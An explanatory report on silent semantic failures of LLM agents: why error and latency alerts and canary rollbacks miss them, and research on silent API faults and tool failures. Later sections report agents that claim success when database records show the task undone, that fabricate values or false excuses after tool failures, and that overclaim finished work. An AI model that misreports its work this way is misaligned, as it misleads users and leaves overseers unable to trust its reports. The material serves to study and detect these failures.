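# Silent semantic failures of LLM agents and the alerts that miss them

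## What error and latency alerts measure, and how they trigger a rollback

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a database query or a payment service. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, book travel, write code and compile reports. They monitor live agents like any other online service. Software counts errors and times responses, and when either measurement gets too high, it alerts an engineer or restores the previous version. These measurements show little about whether an answer was true or whether the agent did what its operator wanted. A silent semantic failure is a run that is wrong, against policy or harmful even though every technical signal indicates success. "Semantic" refers to what an output means, as opposed to its form and delivery.

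Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent for an $80 refund. The model calls one tool to look up the order and another to fetch the refund policy, and both calls succeed. It then writes that the refund is on its way, and the customer closes the chat. But the model never called the payment tool, and the shop's database holds no refund. The operator's dashboard shows three model calls and two tool calls, all successful, in a session that took a few seconds.

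Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing agents, distinguishes a flight-booking agent's closing message from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Its sample test for a refund task grades the conversation and also checks whether the refund has the status "processed". The shop's case is a false success, in which the agent reports that the task is finished but the system's records contradict it.

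The harness is the ordinary code that passes the customer's message to the model, runs the tool calls the model writes, returns the results to the model and delivers the final text. The trace is the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results in one run. *AI agent observability*, a guide from Sentry, which sells monitoring software, shows a trace in which a research agent calls a model, searches some documents, calls the model again, summarizes, and hands over to a second agent that writes the text. Each line can include a duration and an error flag.

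Silent semantic failures come in three kinds, and a single run can involve all three. A wrong run contains a false statement or leaves a false result, like the missing refund, and can be found by checking the facts or the records. An off-policy run breaks the operator's rules, even if it does exactly what the customer asked, for instance by refunding an order long past the return deadline. Someone has to know the rule to find it. A harmful run hurts someone, for example by pasting another customer's home address into a reply.

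### Status codes, latency and the golden signals

Every reply from a web service carries a three-digit HTTP status code. Codes in the 200s mean that the server handled the request, codes in the 400s mean that there was a problem with the request (404 for a page that does not exist), and codes in the 500s mean that the server failed. When code inside a program reaches a condition it cannot deal with, such as a lost database connection, it stops its normal course and raises an exception. If no other part of the program handles the exception, the server usually replies with a 500. The status code reflects how the processing went, and nothing in this mechanism checks whether the text of the reply is factually correct.

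Latency is the time a service takes to answer a request. Engineers measure it in percentiles because an average hides the slow requests. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of requests finish. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (keeping large services running), describes a service that handles 1,000 requests a second with an average latency of 100 milliseconds. Even with that low average, 1% of requests, or ten every second, might easily take five seconds.

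The same chapter names four "golden signals" for any service with users: latency, errors, traffic and saturation. Traffic is the demand on the system, usually measured in requests per second for a web service. Saturation is how full the system is, measured on whichever resource runs out first. Google defines an alert as a notification meant for a human, sent as a ticket, an email or a page to the engineer on call. The chapter recommends keeping the rules that page people simple and tied to a clear failure, because engineers who get too many pages begin to skim them.

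### How a canary release rolls itself back

Alerts matter most just after a change. Most incidents at Google follow a push of new software or configuration, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the companion workbook. Testing before release catches only some problems, because a test environment never exactly matches the live one. Teams therefore use a canary release, in which they send a small share of traffic to the new version for a limited time and compare it with the old version, the control, before releasing it more widely. For an agent, the new version may have a different model, a reworded prompt or a changed tool.

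The comparison can end in several ways. The process may roll the change forward, roll it back or alert a human, write Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, an account of the shared service that automates this analysis at Google. A rule that restores the previous version when a measured value crosses a limit is a rollback trigger. Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, the documentation of a widely used open-source canary tool, spells one out:

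1. The tool sends 20% of traffic to the new version and waits ten minutes. It repeats this at 40%, 60% and 80% before it moves all traffic over.
2. From the 40% step onwards it queries Prometheus, a database of measurements, every five minutes. The query divides the number of requests whose status code is not in the 500s by the number of all requests.
3. A result below 95% counts as a failed measurement.
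4. After three failed measurements the tool aborts the release and sets the new version's share of traffic back to zero.

No human takes part in these steps. The second step uses a broad definition of success, which includes a 404 response and a 200 response that contains nonsense.

For its sample service, a small web application that serves product data, Google considers measuring processor load, memory, return codes, latency and correctness. It picks return codes and latency because they track problems for users most closely. Processor load can rise without affecting users, and false alarms lead operators to ignore or switch off the canary process. The chapter does not argue against measuring correctness, but it discusses the quality of results only for background data pipelines, where it calls quality "completely application-specific", so each team has to build that measurement for itself.

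The method quickly detects the faults it was designed for, such as crashes. Suppose a service handles 20,000 agent sessions a day with 10 requests in each, and a canary gets 5% of the traffic. The canary then receives 10,000 of the 200,000 daily requests, or about 7 a minute if the load is even. If the new version has a bug that crashes 20% of requests, about 14 of the roughly 70 requests the canary handles in ten minutes will end in an error. At the old version's error rate of 0.1%, the same 70 requests would produce 0.07 errors on average. Chance alone would produce two or more errors in only about one ten-minute window in 400 at that rate, so 14 errors clearly show that the error rate has risen.

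Alerts have to count failures separately for each version. A release that fails on 20% of its requests and receives 5% of traffic adds only one percentage point to the service's overall error rate, according to Google's calculation for the same proportions. That increase can be hard to distinguish from other errors, and a 95% success limit on the combined traffic would let the release pass.

If the release instead answers 20% of requests wrongly without crashing, users receive about 14 wrong answers in ten minutes, each with an HTTP 200 status. The expected number of recorded errors stays at 0.07, the same as for the old version, and latency may not change either. On the schedule in the Argo Rollouts documentation, the new version would receive all the traffic after forty minutes, and the service would then send about 40,000 wrong answers a day. A larger canary or a longer wait would not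 help, because the fault does not affect the metric that triggers a rollback.

Error and latency alerts rely on faults showing up in the transport layer, meaning the status codes, exceptions and response times that accompany a message whatever its content. Crashes, overload and lost connections usually do, and for decades these were most of what release engineers worried about. Silent semantic failures don't reliably show up there. A rollback trigger could work just as well with a quality score, provided that somebody can produce one for live traffic.

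### Gray failure, the precedent

Engineers of large cloud systems met a similar gap before they ran language models. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to describe component failures too subtle to detect quickly, such as random packet loss or a severe slowdown. The paper argues that these failures are behind most cloud incidents and that their common feature is "differential observability", in which some parts of a system register it as healthy while others register it as unhealthy.

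In the gray failure model, a system provides a service to "apps", which may be programs, users or operators. Inside the system, an observer gathers information about its health, and a reactor acts on what the observer reports. If the app and the observer both find the system healthy, nothing is wrong, or nothing that matters yet. If both find it unhealthy, as after a crash, the reactor steps in. If only the observer detects a problem, the reactor can repair it before it affects any app. A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy but the observer finds it healthy, so users suffer and the reactor does nothing.

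The simplest instance involves a heartbeat, a message that a server sends periodically to show that it is running. If the part of the server that handles requests hangs while the part that sends heartbeats keeps running, the error handler treats the server as healthy even though no client gets a response. In a similar case on Azure, virtual machines lost their network connection, for example because of a driver bug. The manager program that detects failures received their heartbeats by a local route that did not use the network, so it detected no failure. Recovery began only when a user reported the problem.

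In the refund case, the customer corresponds to the app in the gray failure model, the error and latency monitors to the observer, and the rollback trigger to the reactor. The model fits closely, but two differences make the agent's failure harder to catch. First, gray failure requires an app that notices a problem, whereas the customer leaves the chat content and notices only days later, when no money arrives. Second, gray failures tend to get worse. Huang and colleagues describe a typical course, using a memory leak as the example, in which minor faults lead to visible degradation and then to a complete breakdown that the observer detects. An agent that invents refunds can continue at a steady rate without exhausting a resource.

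### Ordinary software does it too

None of this is peculiar to agents. Google already counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an error, and notes that only end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole system from the outside, can detect it. In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) sampled bug reports from nine widely used systems, including Cassandra, Kafka and MongoDB, and judged that on average 39% of the failures were silent violations of what the system promises. The share ranged from 20% in MongoDB to 57% in ElasticSearch. These are approximate figures from user-reported tickets, and the team kept sampling each system until it had enough cases, but they show that such failures are not rare. The failures can also be serious. In one case, Kafka lost messages after sending the client responses without an error.

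Lou and colleagues also explain that silent violations are harder to detect than gray failures. Generic checks for exceptions or timeouts can still catch a gray failure, but catching a silent violation requires knowing what the particular system is supposed to do.

Agents differ in how far engineers can apply that knowledge. Of the 109 failures that the team studied closely, 87% violated a guarantee stated explicitly in the system's interface specification, documentation or configuration. An engineer can in principle turn such a guarantee into a check, and the team built a tool that partly automates this. It runs old regression tests (tests that developers add after a bug, to catch its return) on the faulty and repaired versions and infers rules from the difference. The rules caught six of seven later failures and reduced throughput by 1.27%. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect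 Silent Failures* (2025) converted existing test code into runtime checks for four large systems, and the checks caught 15 of 20 reproduced failures. Both test sets are small, and both results depend on somebody having already written down what correct behavior is.

That record is incomplete for an agent. The operator can state parts of it, such as that the refund must exist in the database and that its amount must not exceed a limit, but no document states which replies to a free-form question are correct. Anthropic notes that many conversational tasks have several correct solutions, and that experts may disagree on whether a research report is comprehensive. It also describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and "failed" the task as written, although the result served the user better. A reply that differs from the expected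 answer is therefore only weak evidence of a fault, and a reply can match the expected wording even when the database is wrong.

Outputs also vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt completes the same task three times in a row only about 42% of the time. One passed test before release therefore shows that the agent can do the task, but not how reliably. The variation also affects canaries. A handful of 500s stands out because a healthy service produces almost none, but a healthy agent already gives some wrong answers, so a bad release only adds to them.

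The last difference is that an agent's error can look like normal output to the person who reads it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs himself. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page with the status code 400 where the system kept material for its reports. A language model later received the page and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the system delivered as a routine digest. All tests still passed. Wu calls such a system fail-plausible, meaning that it turns an internal error into fluent, believable, false output. His evidence is four incidents in one system, which he and an AI assistant classified without independent reviewers, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often they happen in agents generally. A broken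 program often produces an empty page or an absurd number that a reader can notice, and a language model tends to remove such clues. This difference is one of degree, because ordinary software can also fail without obvious signs, as the Kafka client did when it lost its messages.

### What conventional alerts catch in agents

Many agent faults reach the transport layer. If the company that hosts the model has an outage, calls to it time out or return codes in the 500s. If the agent sends more requests than its contract allows, the host refuses them with a 429 (too many requests). Wu cites a provider's analysis of 156 severe incidents in services that run language models, and describes them as availability and latency failures, "loud by nature". Sentry recommends that teams track the error rate of agent runs, the failure rate of each tool, the median and 95th-percentile latency, and the number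 of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per completed task. In Sentry's example, a tool that fails 12% of the time shows up on the dashboard before users complain.

An agent that repeats the same tool call dozens of times uses more tokens and takes longer than usual, until it triggers a latency alert or reaches a time or step limit. A loop that ends after three or four repetitions triggers neither, because it stays within the normal range for run time and token use.

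When a tool call fails, the harness commonly passes the error text back to the model, the model writes some reply, and the outer request returns a 200. An alert on the outer request alone misses this failure, but an alert on each tool's own errors catches it. The status filter can also hide failures. The query in the Argo Rollouts example excludes only codes in the 500s, so it would count a burst of 429s as successes.

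Even complete coverage of this sort misses calls that complete normally but produce a wrong result. Sentry describes a hypothetical request that makes five model calls and returns a 200 in 4.2 seconds. Every call in the trace succeeds, but in the third model call, the model picks the wrong tool. The tool returns outdated information, which the model then summarizes accurately.

### Four measures of a detector

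Anything that tries to catch the remaining failures has to judge content, and such a detector makes mistakes in both directions. Four numbers describe how many. Suppose the 1,000 sessions that the canary in the example handles in a day include 50 silent semantic failures, and that a detector reviews all of them with these results (the counts are invented):

| | Real failures | Good runs | Total |
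|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, which here is 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real failures, 40 of 135, or about 30%, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong in about seven out of ten flagged runs.

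Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. If only 10 of the 1,000 sessions had failed, the same detector would flag 8 of them along with 99 good sessions, and precision would fall below 8%, with recall and false-alarm rate unchanged. A published precision figure is therefore of little use to an operator whose agent fails much more or less often than the agent in the study. Low precision is also a familiar problem in conventional monitoring. Google recounts that the team behind Bigtable, its storage service, once received so many alerts that it spent its time sorting them and often missed the problems that did affect users.

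Many detectors output a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator sets the limit above which a run is flagged. Lowering the limit raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the limit chosen. It is the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random good run. The 50 failures and 950 good runs form 47,500 pairs, and if the failure scores higher in 41,800 of them, the AUROC is 0.88. A perfect detector reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An error counter gives all 1,000 sessions a score of zero. Ties count as half, so its AUROC for silent failures is exactly 0.5.

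## Wrong tool results and hidden errors that become normal-looking answers

An agent can follow its instructions and still give a false answer because it received wrong information. Sometimes an outside service returns a wrong result with a success code, and the model repeats it. Sometimes the operator's own software produces an error, and the code around the model discards it or passes it on as if it were data. In either case the user sees a normal-looking answer, and no error or latency alert fires.

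### A misnamed filter, from the call to the wrong count

Many agent tools are APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program send requests to another in a fixed format. A silent API failure is a response that has a success code but does not answer the request. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports one in the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI).

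Suppose a biologist asks an agent how many human genes match a search term. The agent's documentation gives the species filter as a separate parameter, `organism=human`, but NCBI expects `human[orgn]` inside the search term. The agent sends the request as documented. NCBI's server ignores the unknown parameter, counts the matching genes of every species and returns the total with status 200. The agent then reports that total as the number of human genes.

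When Dip and colleagues tried a misnamed filter on this database, it returned a count of 37,885 instead of 1,567, so the agent's answer would have been about 24 times the correct number. The response has the right form and does not contradict itself, and repeating the request returns the same number. The trace shows a request that matches the documentation and a successful reply. Exposing the fault requires extra queries, such as one that changes the filter's value to see whether the count changes.

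### How often real services fail this way

The same team probed 15 public research APIs. It sent each one a query without a filter, the same query with the documented filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. For at least one wrong name, ten APIs returned status 200 and exactly the unfiltered count. The overcount was smallest at iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, which returned 18,185 records instead of 11,212. It was largest at ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, or 691 times the correct number. The other five APIs rejected the unknown names with an error.

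Dip and colleagues also looked for capped pages and dropped filters. When a request exceeds the page limit, six of the 14 APIs they could test for capping return fewer records than requested, with status 200 and no error. An agent that counts the rows it received would report too few. Three APIs drop a filter if its value contains a typo, such as a malformed date, and return the unfiltered count. At Europe PMC, a database of biomedical papers, this made counts 19 to 40 times too large. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault.

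The probe measures how services respond to a mistake and gives little evidence of how often agents make one. When seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) used nine of these APIs with correct documentation, they gave the right count in 92.1% of runs on average. The size of the error also matters, because a biologist might question a count 691 times too large but could easily miss one 62% too high, as at iNaturalist.

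A wrong value can do as much damage as a wrong name. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four requests to a commercial people-search service. Its own term for a vice president is `vp`, and it writes a range of 51 to 200 employees with a comma. All four requests returned status 200 without an error message:

| Seniority filter | Company size filter | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
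| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | none | 160,884 |

A reader could take the zero to mean that companies of this size have no vice presidents. When given the hyphenated range, the server dropped the size filter, so the count equals the one without a range. Li and colleagues consider the dropped filter more dangerous than the zero, because an empty result at least looks suspicious to a careful reader.

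They then asked what predicts such failures. An API's schema is a machine-readable description of its parameters. If the schema lists the permitted values, a program can reject any other value before sending the request. Often the values appear only in prose written for human readers, which no program can enforce. The team sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors through a gateway called Monid, which checks each request against the schema. They excluded the requests that the servers interpreted correctly despite the alteration. Of the remaining requests, none of the 111 with the rule in the schema failed silently, compared with 44 of the 61 with the rule only in prose.

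The gateway raised 110 of those 111 errors before the requests reached the vendors. The result therefore supports checking requests against a schema, but it does not show that vendors enforce their own schemas. An agent that calls a vendor directly might get silent failures under both kinds of rule. The authors declare an affiliation with the company that operates Monid. They tested only read-only services that cost two cents a call or less, so 44 of 61 is not an estimate for APIs in general.

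Their survey of published API descriptions, which does not depend on the gateway, covers 2,501 public documents with 721,320 parameters. Of those parameters, 15.2% have any rule that a program can check. Many of the others may not need one, but 40.1% of the documents contain at least one rule written in prose that is missing from the schema.

### What agents do with a plausible wrong number

Dip and colleagues measured how often a wrong count reaches the user. They built a catalog of 400 invented records and had agents count those that matched two or three conditions. They switched on one of six faults in the server, such as dropping the last filter or joining the conditions with OR instead of AND. The catalog returns only a number, so the model cannot inspect the records behind it. Without a fault, the seven open-weight models answered 84.9% of the tasks correctly on average. With a fault,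 they reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs, a correct one in 16.4%, and no count in the rest. The share of wrong counts ranged from 32% to 87% across models.

The average of 74.0% includes one fault that did little harm. Ignoring the word NOT rarely changed the server's count in these tasks, and only 6.2% of answers with this fault were wrong. The average for the other five faults is about 88%.

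A stronger model did not necessarily do better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.6% of the fault-free tasks correctly but reported a wrong count in 89.4% of the runs with a fault. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 62.3% and 59.0% of those runs. The team ran these three models on an internal platform at the biotechnology company Genentech, whose policy bars releasing the logs, so outsiders cannot recheck the three models' catalog results.

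The pattern also held on real services. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name changed. The open-weight models then reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs, and the three GPT-5.6 models did so in 57.8%. All these percentages come from runs with a planted fault. To estimate its own failure rate, an operator would have to multiply them by the share of its runs that meet such a fault, and neither study measured that share in a live deployment.

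Warning the models about wrong data barely helped. One prompt said that an API can return status 200 with wrong data and allowed the models to answer that the count could not be determined. The open-weight models still gave wrong answers in 73.3% of faulted runs. The models could not use the warning to identify a false count because it looks just like a true one.

Warnings help more when the bad result contains a visible clue. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 multi-step tasks with 270 simulated tools for jobs such as booking travel or checking a share price. Nine models were tested on every task, both without a fault and under four fault conditions. An explicit fault returns an error code. An implicit fault returns a well-formed response with corrupted content, such as fields that contradict each other or a physically impossible value.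 Either type can clear after the first call or last for the whole task.

Under the benchmark's definition, an agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route or rightly abandons an impossible task. When the prompt warned about tool failures, agents recovered from 81.4% of explicit faults and about 28% of implicit ones if the fault cleared after one call. For lasting faults, the rates were 38.1% and about 18%. Averaged over both durations, the gap was 37 percentage points.

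The warning helped some models considerably. Without it, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the fault-free tasks and about 6% of those with an implicit fault. With it, the model completed between 25% and 28% of the tasks with an implicit fault. Not all the failures were false answers, because the benchmark also counts a task as failed if the agent stops and reports bad data when a retry or another tool would have worked. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure how well agents complete work after a fault, which is harder than admitting that something went wrong.

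### When the tool returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent writes when it has no value to report. Its benchmark contains 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems in 16 fields, including banking, flights and medical results. Each question requires an exact value that only the tool can supply. The harness forces the model to call the tool, and every call returns an unusable response. Two of the eight failure types carry the status "error", while the other six carry "ok" even though the value is missing, redacted, corrupted, outdated, cut off or in the wrong format.

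Suppose a user asks an agent for a bank balance, and the tool returns "ok" and the value `#Zx!!`. The agent answers honestly if it reports that the service returned something unreadable. It fabricates an answer if it gives a balance of $4,182.30 or presents `#Zx!!` as the balance. It may also decline to answer and blame a policy or missing permission unrelated to the failure. Sethi and colleagues count both fabrications and false excuses as dishonest.

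Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a short operator's prompt telling it to base its answer on the tool's value. It answered dishonestly on 14.1% of the 688 questions in the main analysis (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%). The dishonest share was 0.0% when the tool reported an error, but when the status was "ok", it ranged from 3.5% for truncated responses to 45.3% for redacted values.

The team examined nine agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) and found that none of the prompts that come with them specified what the model should do when a tool fails. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine, the dishonest share reached 24.7%, although the team measured this with a simpler procedure. Adding an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before the answer cut the share under the team's own prompt from 14.1% to 0.87%, so the model could often recognize an unusable value when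 it had a way to report one.

The main figures come from one relatively small model and simulated tools. A larger model from the same family graded the answers, and one person checked 30 of the grades. Three other models also fabricated more often under the operator's prompt than under a neutral one, so the effect is less likely to be a quirk of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 14.1% is far below the 74.0% for false counts, probably because a garbled or redacted value is visible in the response.

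An empty result is harder to interpret because it can be a correct answer. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on everyday questions against the live people-search service. Its department filter accepts at least 18 terms, but the documentation gives only one example, "executive". In all 88 scored attempts with this filter, the model used a term that the service does not accept. The documentation lists the accepted values for two other parameters, and only 9 of 178 attempts with those failed.

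The team then examined 94 conversations in which the agent's last tool result was empty. In 41% of them the agent told the user that no matching people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers at US companies. Agents tried a different term in 11 of the conversations but never found one that worked. One agent tried to fix the problem by removing the department filter and received 42.6 million unfiltered records, the same effect as a dropped filter. Most of the 94 answers expressed some doubt, but 28% said without any doubt that no such people existed.

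The problem did not appear on services from two other vendors, where the models made 355 calls and never got an empty result by sending a value the service didn't accept. One service takes language codes such as `en` and `fr`, which the models already knew. The other searches for cars, and its documentation lists only "used or new" as conditions, although the service also accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task asked for certified pre-owned cars, all 23 requests specified "used" and returned a plausible list of the wrong cars. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. Their automatic test cannot detect it, because the service correctly answered a request that no longer matched what the user wanted.

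### Errors that disappear inside the operator's own system

The status of a tool call helps only if it reaches the model. Ordinary code between the tool and the model can remove it, as several incidents in Wu's study of his personal-assistant system show. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses language models from eight providers and sends its results through messaging apps. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, he documented 22 incidents in which part of the system was failing while the automatic indicators showed no problem. Some lasted for weeks. He sorted them by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanisms recurred in unrelated parts of the system:

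| Class | Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment | Correct code meets unexpected behavior in the operating system or an app | 1 | A wrapper relied on a command that macOS lacks and treated every tool as unavailable |
| B. Wrong assumption | Code relies on a format or file layout that the live system does not have | 4 | A program read a model's output by line position, so one missing line shifted every later field |
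| C. Swallowing and dilution | Software discards an error or strips out its cause | 5 | A summary counted failed checks but not crashed ones, and reported that all rules held |
| D. Fabrication | Misplaced or unlabeled material becomes believable false output | 4 | The system reported a "Hugging Face platform crisis" |
| E. Omitted step or blind diagnostic tool | Someone skips a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool cannot detect the fault | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

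In one example of dilution, daytime jobs used up a backup model provider's free quota. The main provider was already out of use, so the evening digest failed. The backup provider's response included the cause, but an adapter wrapped it in a 502 error, a second program kept only the short description of the error, and a third reduced this to "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Each program handled the error reasonably, but the final alert did not include the quota problem. Wu counts this as a silent failure because nobody could act on the alert, but he acknowledges that others might classify such cases differently.

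In one class E incident, the agent handled an alert and then wrote a note in `HEARTBEAT.md` that the task was complete. The surrounding software reserves that file for its own use, and any text in it turns on a mode in which the model replies with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. Another component removes that code word from outgoing messages, so every later reply to the user was empty, even though each component worked as designed.

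The counts in the table come from a single system and exclude both immediately obvious crashes and failures that nobody had found yet. Wu classified the incidents with Anthropic's model Claude, which also helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under his supervision. He discloses this and has published all 22 reports and the code so that others can check the account.

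### From one malformed byte to a "platform crisis"

The logging bug behind the false report about Hugging Face was only one link in a longer sequence. Every night, a job has a model extract noteworthy points from about 290 saved notes, and then has a model look for connections between them. On the night of the incident, the following happened:

1. Text from a web page contained a broken character, half of a two-part code that is invalid by itself.
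2. The program that was writing the request to the model reached this character, raised an exception and left the request incomplete.
3. The adapter that forwards requests to the model rejected the incomplete request with status 400.
4. A logging function wrote the error message to standard output, the channel from which the calling script collected the model's results. The script stored messages such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if they were points from the notes.
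5. The second model call received these messages with an instruction to find connections between fields. It wrote the analysis of a platform crisis, which the system sent to the user as a digest.

Wu suggests that trouble at a technology platform was the most likely story to fit a set of error codes. He calls the sequence a pollution chain, in which an earlier fault gives a model unsuitable material instead of useful input, and the model turns it into fluent text.

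The error messages were in the model's input, yet it did not report a failure. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably reported a failure when a tool returned an error. The difference may be that the error in those tests was the status of a call the model had just made, whereas in the digest job it appeared among collected notes, with no label identifying it as a failed call.

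Wu concludes that the system is at fault for this kind of fabrication and that the model behaved as its training prepared it to. This is convincing for a false count, which no model could recognize from the response alone, but less so for the digest, because a better model might have recognized the error messages and declined to write about them. The ToolMaze results suggest that models differ in this respect. With the same warning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 43% of the tasks in which an implicit fault cleared after one call, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 28%.

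Nearly every incident in the study had three kinds of cause. The trigger, here the broken character, starts the failure. The amplifier is a design flaw that spreads it, here the logging function that mixed error messages with data. The concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing, here passing tests and a text that looked like any other digest. Fixing only the trigger does little, because the next malformed input would cause the same kind of failure. The most important fix in this case was a one-line change that sent error messages to a separate channel.

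Two of the other three fabrications also began with text that reached a model without a proper label. In one, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions to change his computer's security settings. In the other, a model received a list of the day's research papers as background and announced a software release that never happened.

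In the remaining case, a weekly review job failed to get a response from its model and fell back on a simple text filter, which sent out leftover headings as the review. The job then recorded in its status file that the model had done the work. Wu includes this case among the fabrications, but ordinary code produced the false result, which fits poorly with his claim that the class is specific to systems built on language models.

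## Agents that claim success falsely or succeed by breaking the rules

An agent can also fail because of what the model does or writes, even when every tool returns correct results and the code around the model works as intended. It may announce a refund that it never issued, as the shop's support agent did, or issue the refund correctly but break the shop's rules in the process. It may also write a program that passes all its tests but lets an attacker in.

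### How a database exposes a false claim

Measuring false success requires a record of what happened that does not depend on the agent's words. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) provides one for simulated customer-service tasks. A language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company, and the agent handles the request with tools that read and change a database. At the end, a program compares the database, not the agent's closing message, with the state that a correct solution would leave. For example, an order that should have the status "refunded" must have exactly that status (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

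In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analyzed 9,876 τ²-bench traces from eight model families on the benchmark's public leaderboard. In 1,730 of them, the database ended in the wrong state. Advani classified these failed runs by searching the last message of each for fixed phrases. A run was a false success if the message contained only claims of success, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set", and an honest failure if it contained only admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human agent". This gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. Advani left the other 361 unclassified because their last messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither.

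A person read 200 of the classified traces in full and agreed with 91.5% of the labels. Still, the phrase search is crude and can overcount false successes. "Has been" also matches "your flight has been delayed", and the search does not check whether the action the agent claims is the one that went wrong. If an agent cancels a ticket against the airline's policy and then tells the customer that the ticket has been cancelled, the message is true, but the run counts as a false success because the database is wrong and the message contains a claim phrase. The result could also be an undercount, because some runs were not classified. If all of those contained false claims, the share of false successes among the failures would rise from 36% to 56%.

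### Shares by domain and by model

False success was common in two of the three domains and rare in the third. The last column divides the false successes by all runs, including the successful ones:

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% (48% elsewhere in the paper) | about 10% |
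| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

Barres and Dong designed the telecom domain so that the agent and the simulated customer both have tools to act on a shared system. If the agent says that mobile data works again, the customer can check the phone and object, and the agent then has to continue or admit failure. Advani hypothesizes that this independent check suppresses false claims.

One domain with 15 false successes cannot confirm it. Telecom tasks involve repairing a device, while the others involve bookings and orders. Barres and Dong also found that agents perform markedly worse when they must guide a customer through the steps than when they act alone. Either difference could change how failed runs end. The claim phrases also suit refunds and reservations better than repairs, so a message such as "your data is working now" would go unclassified. These missed messages are unlikely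 to explain the whole gap, because counting every unclassified telecom run as a false success would raise the share only to 21%. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without the customer's tools and compare the closing messages.

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which is trained to reason in writing before it answers. The Qwen model's reasoning averaged 1,274 characters in its false successes, compared with 486 for other models. The model used it to explain why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. One model is not enough evidence that reasoning makes false claims more likely, but its results show that reasoning alone does not prevent them. Because these percentages are shares of failures, a model with a high share can mislead fewer customers than one with a low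 share if it fails much less often.

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping, payment and music apps. An AppWorld agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". This figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and from two of the four agent designs. Advani excluded the other two because they wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs in which they made an entry, which makes the field useless as a self-assessment.

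Agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks and in 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents made an average of 23 calls before falsely claiming success and 37 before admitting failure, so those that claimed success may often have stopped too early.

*CodeActionBench* (2026), in which models write code to control a robot, reports lower shares of false claims. The models judged their own success from camera images, contact feedback and similar evidence, and an independent program checked the result. Three configurations falsely claimed success in 15.0% (3 of 20), 34.2% (13 of 38) and 26.8% (11 of 41) of their failed attempts, which are small samples.

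### Incomplete work that agents present as complete

Comparing databases works when a task ends in a changed record, but many tasks end in a report, and the reader needs to know whether the agent did the work it describes. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with five file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The files fit within each model's context window, the tools worked, and the instructions asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review. A program then checked the trace to see which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the model.

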